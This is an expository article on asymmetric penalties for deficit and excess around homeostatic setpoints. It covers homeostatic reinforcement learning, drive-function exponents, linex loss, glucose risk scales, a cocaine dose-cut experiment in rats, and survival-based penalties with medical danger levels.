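# Asymmetric penalties for excess and deficit around a homeostatic setpoint

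## Setpoints, drives and the squared-deviation penalty

Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature, water and blood sugar, within the narrow range it needs to survive. Models of homeostasis usually penalize any departure from the best level, most often by the squared distance from it, which is the same for an excess as for a deficit of equal size. An asymmetric penalty is larger on one side than on the other. An agent subject to such a penalty may have reason to aim at a different level, judge gambles differently, and hoard or consume different amounts. The direction of each change depends on which side has the larger penalty.

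Suppose a woman's body works best with 40 litres of water in it, which is her setpoint. After a long walk in the heat she is down to 39 litres, so her deviation x, the actual level minus the setpoint, is −1, a deficit. If she then drinks two litres, x becomes +1, an excess. Thirst is the drive, the motivation that the deviation produces. The textbook chapter *Ch. 16 Homeostasis* (2025) counts it, along with hunger and feeling hot or cold, among the outward signs of homeostatic systems. The penalty, D(x), is a function that measures how bad a deviation is. With the squared penalty, D(x) = x², the penalty is 1 whether she is a litre short or a litre over.

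*Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, a philosophical essay on the founders of the subject, traces this thermostat picture to the cyberneticists and reports that many theorists find it too narrow. Some doubt that the body stores a setpoint and speak instead of a settling point, the level at which opposing processes happen to balance. *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) reviews both notions. With a single regulated quantity, one can define a penalty whether or not the brain represents a setpoint, by adding up the pull back towards the balance point over the distance from it. This penalty has its minimum at the balance point, and it is steeper on the deficit side if the body corrects a shortage harder than a surplus.

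### From Hull's drives to a formula

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed a theory of motivation in which a need is a deviation of the body from its best state. The need gives rise to a drive, and whatever reduces the drive reinforces the behaviour that came just before. On this account, a rat learns to press a lever for food because food relieves hunger. The theory dominated its field through the 1940s and 1950s, but it had trouble explaining several findings. Animals eat and drink before they lack anything. Money reinforces behaviour without relieving a bodily need. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk delivered to the stomach through a tube, even though both feed them.

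Two theorists of the brain revived the idea by joining it to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Reinforcement learning ordinarily takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), derived it from the state of the body, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked the scheme out in full. Their drive function takes the deviations x₁, x₂ and so on of all the regulated quantities and returns one number:

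D = (|x₁|ⁿ + |x₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Reward is the drop in this number that an outcome brings about:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Under the squared penalty, the woman at −1 litre earns a reward of 1 for her first litre of water and −1 for her second. The learner can estimate the outcome from taste and smell, which is how the theory accounts for the milk in the tube. The rat never tastes the milk, so it expects nothing from it and does not run for it. Money and warning lights acquire value as in ordinary reinforcement learning, by predicting something that lowers the drive. The definition of reward as a fall in drive is still used. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a study of artificial agents, sets reward equal to a constant times the fall in drive, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the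 one-variable form to salt craving.

The two exponents need some care, because the literature labels them inconsistently. Here n is always the power inside the bracket and m the root outside it, as in the formula above. Setting n = m = 2 gives ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance: shortfalls of 3 and 4 in two quantities make a drive of 5. The 2011 paper has this right. The 2014 paper assigns Euclidean distance to m = n = 1, which is true only when there is a single quantity to regulate; with two, those values give 3 + 4 = 7. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, put m inside the bracket and r outside, and then speak of m and n in the text. None of these distances is the squared penalty. For one quantity the formula collapses to |x| raised to the power n/m, so the square requires n to be twice m. (An appendix of the 2014 paper uses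 the square under the label m/n = 1, which looks like a slip.)

### Maximising reward and minimising deviation

The central theorem concerns what an agent with this reward will do over time. Reinforcement learning discounts the future: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step, along any path that ends at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. Then the sum of discounted rewards is

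(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the sum of discounted drives. D₀ is the same for every path and 1 − γ is positive, so the path that maximizes the sum of rewards also minimizes the sum of deviations.

Under the squared penalty, the woman at −2 litres could return to the setpoint in two steps by passing through −1, and her drive would go from 4 to 1 to 0. If she first became more dehydrated, reaching −3, it would go from 4 to 9 to 0. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 3.9 for the first path and 3.1 for the second. Without discounting, both total exactly 4, because a later fall cancels every rise in drive, so she has no reason to avoid the detour.

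Keramati and Gutkin offered this as an explanation of why animals discount at all. A reviewer for the journal eLife called the argument bizarre, arguing that a body that has reached 45°C never comes back to 37°C, and thought the unpredictability of the future was a more plausible cause. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation and added simulations in which a learning agent avoids extreme states. The objection still applies to the theorem, which considers only paths that return to the setpoint and doesn't include a level beyond which the organism dies. Another reviewer observed that the proof holds only within a theory that already equates reward with drive reduction, and the abstract now includes the words "Within this framework".

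The proof requires only that the drive be zero at the setpoint and the discount factor be below one. It does not assume symmetry, which enters the theory elsewhere, so the theorem also holds for an agent whose penalty for a deficit is five times its penalty for an equal excess.

### Symmetric by construction

The absolute-value bars in the drive function discard the sign of each deviation, so D(−x) = D(x) for any values of n and m. Someone who is a litre short therefore gets zero reward from drinking two litres, because she ends as far above the setpoint as she started below it. She should be indifferent between drinking two litres and drinking nothing, and the same holds for drinking twice any other deficit.

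Keramati and Gutkin explained in 2011 that they concentrate on states below the setpoint because animals are most often there. They derived four properties of reward in that region:

- A larger dose of what the animal lacks is worth more.
- A given dose is worth more to a more deprived animal.
- An unrelated need lowers the value of the dose, so that a thirsty rat works less for food.
- The value of the dose rises ever more slowly as the dose grows, which amounts to an aversion to risk.

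The 2014 paper gives the condition n > m > 1, and one can check that it works. Because n is greater than m, the drive curves upwards, which yields the second and fourth properties. Because m is greater than 1, the needs interact, which yields the third. A plain sum of squares, with n = 2 and m = 1, therefore has no competition between hunger and thirst. The condition printed in 2011, m > n > 2, cannot be right for the formula beside it, because it would make a pellet worth less to a hungrier rat.

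Both papers then extend the results to excess in a sentence. Keramati and Gutkin wrote in 2014 that the equations hold below the setpoint, but that analogous conclusions follow elsewhere because the drive function is symmetric. The mathematics is correct, but applying it to animals is an assumption, since the evidence cited for the effects of need comes from animals that were short of something: rats that press a lever more times for food when hungrier, or animals that lose their appetite for phosphorus when they lack calcium. Neither paper reports a test of whether a rat works as hard to get rid of a surplus as it does to make up an equal shortage.

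The squared-deviation penalty also departed from older feedback models. In those models, as the 2014 paper presents them, the animal acts only when the level falls below the setpoint, which is in effect a one-sided penalty. Keramati and Gutkin simulated both kinds of agent pressing a lever that delivers 1 gram per press for an hour and 0.125 grams thereafter. The older kind moves straight from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a fast one. Theirs produces a short burst of pressing in between, as it makes up a shortfall that it did not expect. This prediction could be tested in animals, though a burst would be evidence against the older rule without showing that excess and deficit are penalized equally.

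### Why the square is the usual choice

The squared penalty is popular in large part because it is convenient. If x is the deviation from the setpoint, the slope of x² is 2x, so the incentive to correct grows in proportion to the deviation. When the system also responds linearly, the best controller is linear. The expected penalty is simple too, since it equals the variance of the level plus the squared distance between the mean level and the setpoint.

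The second reason comes from probability. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that drive is the same thing as surprise in the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that organisms act so as to stay in the states they expect to occupy. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of a state. If evolution has settled a species into states with probability p(x), then, up to a constant that cancels out of every reward,

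D(x) = −ln p(x)

A bell-shaped (normal) distribution with variance σ² gives the squared penalty, D(x) = x²/2σ². Other powers correspond to other symmetric distributions. A power of 1 gives a sharp peak with long tails, and a power of 4 gives a flat top with thin tails. By the same formula, a skewed distribution gives an asymmetric penalty. If animals of some species are often two units too fat and almost never two units too thin, then on this reading being too thin carries a larger penalty than being too fat by the same amount. This conclusion should be drawn with care, because a state may be rare for reasons other than danger, such as being hard to reach.

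The third reason is the most general and probably the best. Take any smooth penalty with its minimum, zero, at the setpoint and expand it in a Taylor series around that point:

D(x) = ½D″(0)x² + ⅙D‴(0)x³ + …

The constant term is zero by assumption and the linear term is zero because the slope vanishes at a minimum. The quadratic term, which is symmetric, comes first. Asymmetry first enters in the cubic term, and the gap between the two sides is

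D(x) − D(−x) ≈ ⅓D‴(0)x³

The ratio of the cubic term to the quadratic term is x·D‴(0)/3D″(0), so the cubic term is negligible for small enough deviations. The penalty D(x) = e⁻ˣ + x − 1 shows how quickly the quadratic approximation, here x²/2, becomes inaccurate as deviations grow, since D rises exponentially with deficit but only about linearly with large excess.

| Distance from setpoint | Cost as deficit | Cost as excess | Half the square | Deficit cost ÷ excess cost |
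|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0052 | 0.0048 | 0.005 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 2.05 | 4.5 | 7.8 |

At a distance of 0.1 from the setpoint, the square is a good approximation on both sides. At a distance of 3, it understates the penalty for deficit by a factor of more than three and overstates the penalty for excess by a factor of more than two. A well-fed animal in a steady environment may stay close to the setpoint, as in the top row, for its whole life, but the approximation fails in emergencies, when mistakes do the most harm. Replacing x with −x gives the mirror case, in which excess is the dangerous side.

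The Taylor series argument fails for some penalties even close to the setpoint. A penalty of 3 per litre below the setpoint and 1 per litre above it has a kink at zero deviation, so it has no Taylor series there. A penalty of 3x² below and x² above has no corner, but its curvature jumps at the setpoint. In both cases the ratio stays 3 to 1 however small the deviation. The argument also gives little support to the general Keramati and Gutkin formula. With one regulated quantity, their drive has an ordinary quadratic minimum only when n/m is exactly 2. A smaller n/m gives infinite curvature or a corner at the setpoint, and a larger one gives zero curvature.

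### The complaint about the exponents

eLife published its reviews alongside Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, and the first reviewer, writing as the originator of the free energy principle, questioned what fixes n and m. A normative theory is supposed to identify what is best, and adding ad hoc parameters, the reviewer wrote, "destroys any uniqueness or optimality properties of the normative explanation". A second critic suspected that the quantitative results came from fine-tuning.

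The authors did not answer the first charge directly, but added a section on limitations. They replied to the second that the essential patterns hold over a wide range of parameter values, that the values differ between experiments because the animals differ (rats in one, pigeons in another), and that in each case they had fitted the first part of the data and predicted the rest. In the paper they suggest that evolution sets n, m and the setpoint, but they do not say to what values. Morville, Friston and colleagues still listed "unprincipled drive functions" among the weaknesses of such schemes in *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* (2018).

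The reply about a wide range of values is fair, but it does not address symmetry. Varying n and m makes the penalty steeper or flatter on both sides at once, so it cannot show whether one side should be penalized more. The theory does not need symmetry either. Yoshida and colleagues say in words that a drive function must have a minimum at the setpoint and increase away from it in every direction, but they do not require equal rates. As a possible source for the shape, they mention an argument by Oliver Hulme and co-authors that drive functions are compatible with curves of survival probability, which may well fall faster on one side than on the other. Keramati and Gutkin suggested that later work relax the "restrictive functional form" of their drive, which might then explain unequal attitudes to gains and losses. In the same year, Park and Van Leeuwen (2014) argued from psychology in *The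 asymmetric behavioral homeostasis hypothesis* that basic motives flex in one direction. Neither the theorem nor the idea of a drive requires equal penalties for excess and deficit, and the Taylor series supports them only for small deviations from a smooth minimum, so it remains open whether a litre too little and a litre too much should carry the same penalty.

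## What makes a penalty asymmetric

The simplest asymmetric penalty gives each side of the setpoint its own slope, a per unit of deficit and b per unit of excess. Another version squares the deviation x first, which gives ax² below the setpoint and bx² above it. In both cases, the penalty for a deficit is a/b times the penalty for an equal excess, whatever its size.

The linear-exponential loss, or linex, is smooth and has no fixed ratio:

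D(x) = k(eᶜˣ − cx − 1)

The penalty grows exponentially on one side and approaches a straight line on the other. The exponential side is deficit when c is negative and excess when c is positive. The multiplier k scales the whole penalty. The penalty e⁻ˣ + x − 1 from the Taylor series argument is the linex loss with k = 1 and c = −1. The economist Hal Varian introduced the form for property-tax assessment, where excess is the costlier error. An overvaluation can provoke an expensive appeal, while an undervaluation only loses some revenue. Arnold Zellner later developed its use in statistical estimation.

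A one-sided penalty sets one of the weights to zero. A penalty can also be zero across a band of levels and rise outside it, possibly more steeply on one side. Such a penalty has no single setpoint, because every level in the band is equally good.

| Penalty | Below the setpoint | Above the setpoint | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal slopes | −3x | x | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
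| Unequal quadratic weights | 3x² | x² | 12 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Linex | e⁻ˣ + x − 1 | e⁻ˣ + x − 1 | 4.39 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| One-sided | x² | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Band from −½ to ½, unequal walls | 3(−x − ½) beyond the band | x − ½ beyond the band | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In all five rows, the penalty is larger for a deficit than for an equal excess, and replacing x with −x swaps the two sides. The linex ratio grows with distance and is almost 4 at two units. A single ratio of weights fully describes the asymmetry only when both sides have the same shape. If the penalty were 3 per unit for a deficit and x² for an excess, the deficit penalty would be larger at distances below 3 and smaller beyond that.

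### Patterns that look like asymmetry

A mistake about the setpoint can also make a symmetric penalty look asymmetric. Suppose a woman's body works best with 41 litres of water, but her doctor believes the figure is 40. If x is the number of litres above 40, her penalty is (x − 1)², which is 4 at a litre below 40 and 0 at a litre above. The doctor might conclude that she tolerates excess very well, but her penalty is symmetric around 41 litres.

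Keramati and Gutkin give a less obvious example. To model overeating, they add a bonus T to the reward for tasty food, whatever the animal's need. They show that under a squared penalty, which is symmetric, a bonus of T on a portion of size K has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K. In their simulation, which also used a symmetric penalty, agents that began 50 units short returned to the setpoint on plain food but settled above it on tasty food with the same nutritional content.

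Unequal distances to the two lethal limits also don't by themselves make a penalty asymmetric. If the woman would die at 6 litres below her setpoint or 10 litres above it, her penalty between those limits could still be x² on both sides. The unequal distances do give her a reason to have an asymmetric penalty, because a random disturbance is more likely to carry her past the nearer limit. The penalty can also be asymmetric when the limits are equally distant, for instance if a shortage makes her weak long before it kills her but a surplus does not.

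Speed of correction is misleading for a different reason. She can drink a litre of water in a minute or two, but her kidneys need an hour or more to excrete one. This difference reflects what stomachs and kidneys can do, and a deficit and an excess of water might harm her equally. Park and Van Leeuwen compare the body to houses in northern Europe, which tend to have heating but no cooling. Suppose a day 5 degrees too hot is as unpleasant as one 5 degrees too cold, at 25 units each. With 100 cold days and 3 hot days a year, heating prevents 2,500 units of unpleasantness and cooling would prevent 75. If either system costs the equivalent of 500 units a year, the household will install only the heating. The thermostat then responds only to cold, although the people inside dislike heat and cold equally.

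The same problem affects a penalty constructed by adding up the body's pull back towards its setpoint. This penalty measures how hard the body corrects a deviation. It also measures harm only if a given effort burdens the body equally, and is equally worthwhile, for excess and deficit.

### The asymmetric behavioral homeostasis hypothesis

Park and Van Leeuwen propose that many motivations are easier to raise than to lower. They assume that deviations in one direction often do more harm than deviations in the other. Each direction usually needs its own corrective mechanism, just as separate hormones raise and lower blood sugar. If maintaining the mechanism for the less harmful deviation would reduce fitness more than tolerating that deviation, natural selection may leave the mechanism weak or absent. They therefore predict that a cue that strengthens a motivation will have a clear effect,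 while the opposite cue will have little or none.

One example is a person who keeps 2 metres away from a venomous snake. If the distance shrinks to 1 metre, fear rises and the person backs off. If it grows to 3 metres, fear does not fall by a matching amount, and nothing draws the person back to 2 metres.

Testing the hypothesis requires a cue in each direction and a neutral baseline, and Park and Van Leeuwen found very few studies with all three. Huang and colleagues ran one during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. After a reminder of disease, vaccinated people were less prejudiced against immigrants than unvaccinated people. Without the reminder, the two groups did not differ significantly, so vaccination had not pushed prejudice below its normal level. In another study, Rodeheffer, Hill and Lord asked white participants to sort biracial faces into black and white. Thinking about scarcity led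 participants to label more faces black than the control group did, but thinking about abundance made no difference.

The evidence in the third case is mixed. Leary and colleagues told some participants that a group had included them and others that it had excluded them, and measured their self-esteem before and after. Exclusion lowered participants' self-esteem from their earlier scores, and inclusion did not significantly raise it, as the hypothesis predicts. But when Leary and colleagues compared only the later scores, included participants scored higher than everyone else, and excluded participants scored similarly to the controls. Park and Van Leeuwen prefer the before-and-after comparison because it removes random differences between people. That is reasonable, but the other result still counts against the hypothesis.

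This is weak evidence because a study can fail to find a difference that exists, especially if the motivation is already near zero at baseline and has little room to fall. Park and Van Leeuwen acknowledge that there are almost no direct tests and that null results are less likely to be published.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, it explains an animal's response to a deviation rather than the penalty for it. It assumes unequal penalties, and it predicts an unequal response only with the further premise about the burden of a second mechanism. The house with heating shows that unequal responses can also arise without unequal penalties, so an observer cannot infer the penalties from the response. For example, Park and Van Leeuwen correctly note that no urge after overeating or overdrinking is comparable to hunger or thirst. But the kidneys dispose of surplus water without an urge, so we can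 infer little from its absence about how harmful the surplus is.

### Symmetry depends on the scale

Whether a penalty is symmetric also depends on the units in which one measures the level. Take any smooth penalty D that is zero at the setpoint and rises steadily on both sides, and define a new scale

y = sign(x) × √D(x)

where sign(x) is −1 for a deficit and +1 for an excess. Squaring both sides gives D = y², so on the new scale the penalty is a plain symmetric square. Because y always rises when x rises, it is a legitimate measure of the same quantity, much as pH is a legitimate measure of acidity. For the linex loss in the table, deviations of −2, −1, 1 and 2 become −2.10, −0.85, 0.61 and 1.07.

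The method does not work for a one-sided penalty. Every excess has zero penalty, so every excess has y = 0, and different excesses become indistinguishable on the new scale. A zero-penalty band causes the same problem. No one-to-one change of scale can give an unpenalized excess the same penalty as a deficit, so one-sidedness is an asymmetry that does not depend on units.

Blood glucose provides a worked example from medicine. Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues (2000), in *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data*, set out a scale that they had first published in 1997. Most meters read from 1.1 to 33.3 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and the target range for a patient with insulin-dependent diabetes is 3.9 to 10. The low end is cramped and the high end is long. Kovatchev and colleagues wanted a scale on which both the whole range and the target range would be symmetric around zero. They chose a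 power of the logarithm and solved for the constants. If G is the glucose level in mmol/L, then

f(G) = 1.794 × [(ln G)^1.026 − 1.861]

risk(G) = 10 × f(G)²

The multiplier 1.794 makes the risk run from 0 to about 100. The risk is lowest at 6.25 mmol/L, where f is zero. It is a symmetric parabola when plotted against f, but steeply asymmetric when plotted against mmol/L. A reading of 2.0 has a risk of about 44, while 10.5, which is equally far above 6.25, has a risk of about 9.5. A high reading must reach about 19 to be as risky as 2.0.

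These equivalences come largely from the two assumptions. Requiring the ranges to be symmetric makes 3.9 exactly as risky as 10, and 1.1 as risky as 33.3, without using any patient data. The figure of 33.3 is the top of most meters' range, so the constants would be different if most meters had a different upper limit. David Rodbard compared several rescalings of glucose and used a plain logarithm for charts, which triples the share of the axis given to low readings. He wanted to help doctors spot them, which is a good reason for choosing a scale but does not establish how dangerous they are.

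As evidence for their scale, Kovatchev and colleagues applied it to a month of home readings from 96 adults with diabetes, and could reject a normal distribution at the 1% level for only 5 of them. If drive is the negative logarithm of probability, a normal distribution implies a squared penalty on the f scale, but a reading can be rare without being harmful.

The Low Blood Glucose Index averages the risk over a patient's readings, counting only those below 6.25. Its mean was 5.2 in patients who had had at least two severe episodes of low glucose in the previous year and 2.0 in those who had had none. Together, the index, how fast the risk changed and the patient's history accounted for 46% of the variation in severe episodes over the following six months. The corresponding index for high readings had a correlation of 0.7 with a standard blood marker of average glucose.

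So each branch of the curve tracks the harm it is meant to track, but neither result compares the two branches. Justifying the claim that 2.0 is as bad as 19 would require deciding how much long-term damage from high glucose is as bad as one severe episode of low glucose, which Kovatchev and colleagues did not attempt.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Changing the scale relabels each level without changing its penalty. Two equally bad levels therefore remain equally bad, whether we write them as 3.9 and 10 mmol/L or as −0.88 and 0.88. An agent that minimizes its expected penalty also keeps the same preferences among gambles, because the penalties and probabilities are unchanged.

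For example, suppose a patient must choose between a steady reading of 10.5 and a coin toss that leads to either 3.0 or 9.5. The coin toss has an average reading of 6.25, the best possible level, but its average risk is about 12.4, against 9.5 for the steady reading. The patient should choose the steady reading on either scale, even though it is outside the target range. However, whether the coin toss is centred on the best level depends on the scale, because its average on the f scale is −0.29, which is on the low side.

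Transforming the penalty itself can change which gambles an agent prefers. Suppose a deficit of x carries a penalty of 3x². A certain deficit of 1 has a penalty of 3, while an even chance of a deficit of 1.5 or none has an average penalty of 3.375, so the agent prefers certainty. Replacing the penalty with its square root changes these figures to 1.73 and 1.30, and the agent prefers the gamble. The same pairs of levels are still equally bad, so knowing those pairs is not enough to predict how an agent will gamble.

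Asymmetry is more than a matter of labels, because rescaling only moves it from the penalty to the effects of events. A snack that raises glucose by 2 mmol/L moves a patient by 0.95 on the f scale if she starts at 3 mmol/L, but by only 0.34 if she starts at 10. Someone who used a squared penalty on the f scale and ignored this difference would plan badly. It is usually sensible to choose a scale on which meals, losses and control errors have roughly the same size at every level, such as litres for water. On such a scale, a difference between the penalties for equal deviations has practical consequences.

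### Cutting the dose

A one-sided penalty stays one-sided in any units, so it makes sense to test for it in behaviour. One test is to look for the burst of pressing that Keramati and Gutkin predict after a cut in dose.

Suppose a dose raises an animal's level by 1 unit and the setpoint is 0. An animal with a symmetric penalty does best to wait until its level falls to −0.5, because a dose then takes it to +0.5 and it spends equal time on each side of the setpoint. If the dose drops to 0.125 without warning, the animal still waits until it reaches −0.5. The first press raises it only to −0.375, so it presses three more times in quick succession to reach the setpoint. After that it presses at a steady rate, faster than before the cut. An animal with a one-sided penalty presses whenever its level falls to the setpoint, so it never has a shortfall to make up and doesn't show this burst of presses.

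Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, ran the test with 21 rats that pressed a lever for cocaine. In their theory, cocaine raises an internal quantity, probably connected with dopamine in the brain's reward system, towards a setpoint. The rats received 1 milligram per injection in the first hour of each session and 0.125 milligrams in the second. After the dose was cut, the first two intervals between injections were significantly shorter than those between the 10th and 20th responses, by which time the researchers assumed the rats had settled down. This burst of responses contradicts earlier models in which the rat responds as soon as the drug level falls below a threshold.

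Another possible explanation is that animals sometimes respond faster for a while when an expected reward shrinks or disappears. A rat that did this would produce short intervals even without a setpoint. The regulated quantity is also uncertain, because the experiment recorded lever presses, not dopamine or the level of cocaine in the brain. A burst of responding for food or water would be more convincing, because those needs are better understood.

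Even at face value, the result does not show that the penalty is symmetric. With a deficit weight of a and an excess weight of b on the squared deviation, the animal should press when its deficit reaches

1/(1 + √(a/b))

of a dose. This is 0.5 when the weights are equal. It falls to 0.37 when deficit costs three times as much as excess and rises to 0.63 when excess costs three times as much as deficit. The animal would need about three small doses to make up the shortfall in one case and about five in the other, so there would be a burst either way. With a deficit weight 100 times the excess weight, the shortfall would be 0.09 of a dose, which a single small dose would cover, and the burst would disappear. The burst in the rats is thus evidence that excess has some cost, but a missing burst would not have shown that excess is free.

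Measurements of the level just before each press would be more informative. Keramati and colleagues point out that their theory predicts a different level for each dose, whereas the threshold models predict the same level for all of them. Such measurements could also reveal the shape of the penalty. If the level falls at a steady rate, the average penalty is lowest when the animal presses at a level as bad as the one the dose takes it to. Each dose size would then identify a different pair of equally bad levels. For cocaine the calculation would need a correction, because the body removes the drug faster when there is more of it.

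## Why deficit and excess differ in cost for living things

Lever presses can at best reveal which levels an animal treats as equally bad. Death rates would show how bad those levels are. Let s(x) be the chance that an animal survives some period, such as a day, at deviation x. To survive three days it must survive each one, so its overall chance is the product of the three daily chances. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, which suggests the penalty

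D(x) = −ln s(x)

Among known paths, the one with the lowest total penalty then gives the best chance of survival. This penalty resembles the earlier formula −ln p(x), but p measures how often animals are in a state, while s measures how often they survive it.

Suppose an animal has a 0.90 chance of surviving the day at three units of deficit and a 0.99 chance at three units of excess. The penalties are about 0.105 and 0.010, so the penalty for the deficit is roughly ten times as large. The animal would have a 35% chance of surviving ten days at that deficit, against 90% at the excess. If it runs some risk even at the setpoint, we can subtract the penalty there so that D starts from zero. This changes the ratio of the penalties but leaves every reward the same. With a survival chance of 0.995 at the setpoint, the two penalties become 0.100 and 0.005, and the penalty for the deficit is twenty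 times as large.

In *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024) use survival in this way to model fruit flies. They set a fly's daily chance of starving at e^(−3.9M), where M is its energy reserve as a fraction of the maximum. The chance is 2% with a full reserve, 14% with half and 38% with a quarter. The reserve cannot exceed its maximum, so the model penalizes only deficit. The 3.9 comes from the 50-day lifespan of well-fed flies, but the exponential shape is an assumption. They know of no experiment that measured how a fly's risk of death depends on its reserve, although they think one would be straightforward.

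They also consider a fly that has only a small, constant risk of death until its reserve reaches zero, when it dies. Its penalty for the day is the same at every reserve level that is certain to last until nightfall. A low reserve is still dangerous, because the fly may run out the next day. A penalty based on survival therefore depends on the length of the period over which survival is measured, and a short period can miss later dangers.

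### Expected penalty and expected survival

When the outcome is uncertain, minimizing the expected penalty does not always maximize the chance of survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a fixed level that gives it a 0.80 chance of survival and a coin toss between levels that give it chances of 0.99 and 0.63. The coin toss gives the higher overall chance, 0.81, but its expected penalty is 0.236, against 0.223 for the fixed level. An agent that minimizes expected penalty therefore picks the fixed level, even though this lowers its chance of survival.

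Averaging the logarithms of survival chances gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Certain death has an infinite penalty, so an agent that does this would choose a 50% chance of dying over a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of certain death and excellent prospects otherwise. An agent that wants to survive should average the survival chances first and then take the logarithm.

The difference hardly matters when all the risks are small, because −ln s is then almost equal to the chance of dying, 1 − s. The average logarithm is also the right quantity for a family line whose members are all struck by drought at once, because the line's size over many generations depends on the product of its growth factors in good and bad years. Natural selection may therefore favour animals that are more cautious than their own survival requires.

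### The case for quadratic costs

In the 1970s the biologists Richard Sibly and David McFarland gave an evolutionary argument for the squared penalty. They treated behaviour as a problem in control theory, in which natural selection has shaped the animal to keep its total penalty low. They argued that risk rises disproportionately as an animal moves from its best state towards a lethal limit, and that a quadratic is the simplest function that does this.

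This is a good argument for a penalty that curves upwards, but not for a symmetric one. Fitting a quadratic to the survival chances of 0.90 below the setpoint and 0.99 above it gives a weight of 0.0117 below and 0.0011 above. A quadratic also fails close to a lethal limit, where the survival chance s approaches zero and −ln s grows without bound while x² stays finite.

The survival-based penalty answers Morville and colleagues' complaint about "unprincipled" drive functions. In *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019) suggest that survival-based constraints could avoid some of the difficulties of homeostatic reinforcement learning. The penalty −ln s has no exponents to choose, but the modeller must find the survival curve, and few such curves exist. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine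 Responding*, a study of salt craving, likewise lists how to observe the drive function as an open problem.

### Which side is more dangerous

Medicine supplies rough danger levels in place of full survival curves. The figures below are approximate and apply to adult humans.

| Quantity | Usual level | Dangerous deficit | Dangerous excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 5 mmol/L | Below 3: confusion, then seizures or coma, in minutes to hours | Above 15: damage to eyes, kidneys and nerves, over years |
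| Oxygen | 13 kilopascals in arterial blood | No supply to the brain: unconsciousness in about 10 seconds, lasting damage in about 5 minutes | Pure oxygen at sea level: lung injury after about a day |
| Core temperature | 37°C | Below 28: the heart may stop | Above 42: often fatal within hours |
| Blood potassium | 3.5–5.0 mmol/L | Below 2.5: weakness and abnormal heart rhythms | Above 6.5: the heart may stop, sometimes with little warning |
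| Blood sodium | 135–145 mmol/L | Below 120: the brain swells | Above 160: the brain shrinks |

For glucose, deficit is clearly worse in the short run. The brain runs mainly on glucose and stores very little of it. A level 3 mmol/L below normal is an emergency, while a healthy person may briefly reach 3 mmol/L above normal after a large meal. Park and Van Leeuwen use the same comparison to illustrate unequal harm. Excess can also kill quickly in someone with diabetes who has no insulin, but much of that danger comes from acids that build up when the body burns fat without insulin.

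The asymmetry is even greater for oxygen. The body holds only a few minutes' supply, and the haemoglobin in arterial blood is already about 97% full, so breathing richer air adds little. Oxygen becomes poisonous at high pressure, and a diver who breathes too much of it at depth can have convulsions within minutes, but no land animal encounters such pressures in nature.

For core body temperature, excess is more dangerous than deficit. The upper lethal limit is about 5 or 6°C above normal, whereas the heart usually keeps beating until the body has cooled by 9°C or more. In 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish doctor, survived cooling to 13.7°C after she fell through ice in Norway. Cold reduces the brain's need for oxygen by slowing the body's chemistry, while heat speeds up that chemistry and damages proteins.

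Potassium also has a reputation for being worse in excess, but the comparison depends on the scale. The middle of the normal range is 4.25 mmol/L, and the danger levels are 2.5 for deficit and 6.5 for excess. Deficit looks worse on a linear scale, because its limit is 1.75 from the middle and the limit for excess is 2.25 away. But the voltage across a heart cell depends on the logarithm of the potassium concentration outside it. On a logarithmic scale the excess limit is nearer, because 6.5 is the middle value multiplied by 1.5 and 2.5 is the middle value divided by 1.7.

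A better reason to fear excess potassium is that it can develop quickly. About 98% of the body's potassium is inside cells, and only about 14 litres of fluid lie outside them. A meal containing 40 millimoles would raise the level in that fluid by almost 3 mmol/L if none of the potassium entered the cells. A severe deficit usually takes days of vomiting, diarrhoea or loss through the kidneys. Because excess happens more easily, an agent has a reason to be wary of it even if equal deviations do equal harm.

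Too much or too little water or sodium is dangerous. Suppose the woman with 40 litres of water has a sodium level of 140 mmol/L and neither gains nor loses salt. Losing 5 litres of water would raise her sodium level to 160, and gaining 6.7 litres would lower it to 120. Both high and low sodium levels have killed people, including marathon runners whose levels fell because they drank far more than they sweated out.

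The danger of a given sodium level also depends on how fast it developed. A fall to 120 within a few hours can cause fatal brain swelling, but over about two days brain cells shed dissolved substances and the swelling subsides. If doctors then restore normal sodium too quickly, they can injure the brain. A penalty that depends only on x cannot represent these effects of timing.

### Essential nutrients

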